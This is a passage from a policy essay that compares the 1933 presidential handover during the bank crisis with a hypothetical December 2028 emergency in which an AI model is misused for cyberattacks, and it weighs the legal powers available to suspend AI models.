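The moments may not be random either. An attacker who wants a slow response can choose the weeks when one president is leaving and the next has no powers. If an attack is *w* times as likely on a day in the handover as on any other day, the chance that it falls in the handover is

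74*w* ÷ (74*w* + 1,387).

That gives 14 per cent if *w* is 3, and 35 per cent if *w* is 10. Nobody knows the right value. Attackers also cannot choose when they will be caught. In December 2020, forty days after the election, American officials learned that intruders had entered the networks of several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The intruders, whom the government later identified as Russian intelligence, had been there for months, and it was apparently by chance that they were discovered during a handover.

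In 1933 the handover itself worsened the panic, because people were guessing what Roosevelt would do to the dollar. A cyberattack has no such direct link to the election result. The closest equivalent is probably AI companies acting on what they expect from the next president. A developer might hurry a release if it expects a stricter president, or put off an expensive repair if it expects a more lenient one.

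### A suspension order in December 2028

Suppose that on 15 December 2028, with 36 days left in the outgoing president's term, investigators find that criminals have used a popular AI model to break into the computers of hospitals and water companies across the country. The attacks are continuing. Officials want the developer to suspend the model until somebody works out how the criminals got round the safeguards, and they may want other companies to suspend similar models too.

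Only the outgoing president, or an official who answers to that president, could give a federal order. The best guide to how this might go is a dispute from June 2026. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days after the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, Amazon's chief executive told the White House he was worried about ways to bypass the model's safeguards. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

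When that failed, the Commerce Department used export controls. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. The company could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

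The government had therefore taken a leading model offline three days after its release, but on disputed legal grounds. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies these as a clause in the export regulations and a section of a 2018 Act that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the regulations offer only a "plausible hook". It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. The Cato Institute quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who think such rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" rather than a system that anyone can question at any time.

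Hoover's Attorney General had much the same worry about the Trading with the Enemy Act. The government did not publish the 2026 order, which Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The order is also a limited precedent for December 2028 because it covered only foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners. If developers can check nationality by then, the same order would leave the model running for Americans and for any criminal using a stolen American account.

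The other laws that a president might try have gaps too:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act dates from 1977, when Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime. It applies only to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and investigators may not know within days where the criminals are.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. Switching off a product would stretch it further.
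- The Department of Homeland Security can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect dangerous software, as it did in December 2020, but that power does not reach private companies.

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to let Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm", Law360 reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors evidently did not think existing law was clear enough. Such a bill, if passed, would remove much of the doubt in the example, though officials would still have to show that this model met the standard.

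### Who would know what was happening?

In 1933 the government had most of the facts that mattered from its examiners' reports on the banks. In an emergency in December 2028, the developer would have the records of who had used the model and for what, and its engineers would understand the safeguards better than any official. In June 2026 the White House heard about the weakness in Fable 5 from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, after asking it for feedback.

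Since then the administration has tried to get such warnings sooner. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary and one of the task force's leaders, will build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and ways round their safeguards. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

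If the system is working in 2028, the outgoing administration might know within hours what it learned only by asking around in 2026. The president-elect's team would be much further behind. The White House has a framework for vetting new models before release, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could not establish which models it covered. Unless the details are made public, the next president's advisers may first learn how the government decides that a model is dangerous from outgoing officials who want their support, or from the company resisting those officials.

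### What could officials ask of the president-elect?

The outgoing president would not need the successor's permission but might badly want their support, because a developer that expects the order to disappear on 20 January has a reason to fight it. Judges tend to give the government leeway on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out, so a lawsuit might well fail. But if a judge paused the order during the lawsuit, the developer would only have to keep the case going for 36 days.

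The president-elect's most useful promise would be that the suspension will stay in force after the inauguration until independent testers have checked the repair. That would remove the company's reason to wait. It would also be the narrowest promise, committing the new administration on only one model for a few weeks. It resembles the promise about Congress that Mills wanted on the night of 2 March 1933. The president-elect could go a little further and support a law protecting companies from customers' lawsuits if they obey the order.

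An outgoing president might also ask the successor to endorse the administration's whole approach to AI, on the grounds that uncertainty about future rules was making companies hard to deal with. Hoover made a similar request of Roosevelt in his letter of February 1933. A president-elect who had just won on a different AI policy would have good reason to refuse, and the refusal might make agreement on the narrower request less likely.

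### What would five weeks of delay mean?

The damage from waiting would depend mostly on whether the attack was spreading. Suppose the criminals break into ten organizations on the first day. At that daily rate, they will have broken into 360 by the inauguration. If the daily number doubles every week, the total will be about 100 after one week and about 3,300 by the inauguration. In the second case, a president who acts after a week instead of leaving the problem to the successor prevents nearly all the damage. These figures are invented, and a real attack would eventually run short of easy targets.

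A suspension also disrupts the work of the model's users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's briefing, warned businesses that such an order can reach models built into internal tools and autonomous agents. In the example, some hospitals would probably be using the suspended model to run their own systems, or even to repair the damage. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, nineteen days after the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A suspension of that length starting on 15 December would end on 3 January. If it lasted a few weeks longer, it would still be in force when the new president took office.

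Officials could reduce this harm by restoring access in stages, much as Mills planned to reopen the soundest banks first. Mayer Brown's briefing describes a rough precedent in which a company, at the government's request, released new models first to a "small group of trusted partners".

### Where the comparison with 1933 holds

The strongest similarity is doubt about the president's legal powers, though it might not have the same effect. Hoover read his Attorney General's advice as a reason to wait. In June 2026 the administration acted within about a day of hearing the complaint, on a legal theory that nobody had tested against a working AI model. An outgoing president in 2028 might be just as bold, in which case the handover would cause little delay at first. It would cause more trouble later, when somebody had to decide how soon the suspension could safely end.

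Blame would work much as it did in 1933. A president who suspended a model that millions of people rely on would be blamed for the disruption, but no one would see the attacks the suspension prevented. A president with five weeks left in office would be tempted to keep asking for more evidence. The developer may prefer to be ordered to suspend the model, because it could then tell its customers it had no choice. New York's large banks took a similar position on their own closure.

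The president-elect would also want to keep a free hand and would have less to gain each day from giving it up, as Roosevelt did in the war of attrition with Hoover. How much this matters depends on how far the candidates had disagreed about AI during the campaign. If they had barely disagreed, the winner would lose very little by endorsing a suspension.

### Where it breaks down

A believable promise from Roosevelt might have eased the run on gold, but a president-elect's statement cannot repair a hospital's computers or stop a program that is already copying itself between machines.

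A joint statement from both leaders could still help with the public's reaction. If an AI attack interrupted card payments, for example, people might start an ordinary bank run by withdrawing cash for fear of worse to come. The statement might calm them, but the attack would continue.

Speed is another difference. On the night of 2 March 1933, Mills and Woodin could bargain until 2 a.m. because no bank would open before morning. An automated attack continues overnight. If it does most of its damage in six hours, the sitting president will have to act alone or not at all. If the danger builds up over many months, most decisions can wait for the new president. The deadlock of 1933 is therefore most likely to recur in emergencies that last between a few days and a few weeks, when there is time to argue but the decisions cannot wait until January.

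Private companies also have more direct control over AI systems than the government does. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers without an order. It may lose customers to competitors, but it does not face ruin the way a bank did if it closed while nearby banks stayed open. So the quickest solution may not involve either president. The Commerce Department issued its 2026 order only after Anthropic had turned down a voluntary request, which suggests that relying on a company to act works only when the company agrees about the danger.

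In some cases nobody could suspend the model. If its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), or criminals have stolen them, anyone with a copy and suitable computers can keep running it. A governor could order a bank to close, but neither a president nor a company can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Which arrangements would a new president inherit?

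Much of what the American government has set up for AI emergencies depends on the president who created it. The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). All four of its leaders hold posts that a new president normally fills with someone else. When Trump announced the force, he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted, and its first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

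Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check that the monitoring worked, and have a committee of each company's board oversee these efforts. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies could keep these promises under a new president, but nobody could force them to.

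The vetting framework comes from an executive order of June 2026. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticized the order for relying on broad presidential discretion and avoiding the ordinary rulemaking process. The next president could use the same discretion to abolish the framework by signing another order.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the December 2028 example, American officials could use the channel to ask whether an attack that seemed to come from China really did. But Chinese officials might hesitate to make commitments to officials who were about to leave office, as European governments did in December 1932.

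The other understanding with China is even weaker. In November 2026, VOA reported that the US Treasury Secretary had said Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. A new president who wanted to keep the agreement would have to ask the people who were at the talks what it was.

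| Arrangement in late 2026 | Basis | Could a new American president end it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's decision | Yes |
| Accord with six AI companies | Voluntary promises | The president could abandon it, but companies could keep their promises |
| Framework for vetting new models | Executive order | Yes |
| Export controls | Act of Congress and regulations | The president could lift a particular order, but not repeal the Act |
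| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announcement after a summit | Yes, by not using it |
| Human control of military AI decisions | Spoken understanding | Yes |
| European Commission's powers | European Union law | No |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most secure powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). An American election does not affect these powers, and the current Commission's term runs until late 2029.

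A European restriction would have some of the weakness of the state bank holidays of 1933, because it would apply only in Europe and attackers could use the model from elsewhere. But the June 2026 order also covered only some of the model's users, and Anthropic switched the model off for all of them. If a developer could not separate its European customers from the rest, a European decision might lead to the model's suspension in America while US officials were still debating what to do.

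### The danger of agreeing on powers in advance

Congress could give the president a clear power to suspend AI systems, and officials could keep a draft order ready, as Awalt and Wyatt did in 1933. The main objection is that presidents might abuse the power, and critics of the 2026 order think this has already happened. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The think tank describes the June order as export controls applied "selectively on a disfavored firm", with no published criteria. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that sanctions on AI companies can threaten constitutionally protected expression, and that few clear rules limit them.

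The history of the bank holiday supports these critics. Congress widened the wartime clause to cover peacetime emergencies, and forty years later a Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency ever since.

A handover adds to the danger. A president with five weeks left and no more elections to face could use the power against a company that had supported the other side, or create a problem for the successor. Requiring the president-elect's consent would prevent some of this, but it would recreate the deadlock of 1933.

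Still, the lack of a specific law did not stop the government in June 2026, when it used a vague power through a secret order. A statute with published criteria and a quick hearing before a judge would probably restrain a president more than the present arrangements do, if courts could treat it as the only route to a suspension. If Congress merely added it to the existing powers, a president could still use whichever law had the fewest conditions.

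An expiry date would especially help with the handover. If an order issued in December lapsed a week after the inauguration unless the new president renewed it, the outgoing president could act without asking the successor for a promise, and the successor would remain free to set their own policy. But expiry dates alone are a weak check. The first national emergency under the 1977 Act began in 1979, over the hostages in Iran, and every president since has renewed it. Congress could require its own vote for any renewal. Under the Twentieth Amendment, a new Congress will meet on 3 January 2029, in time to debate a December order before the new president takes office.
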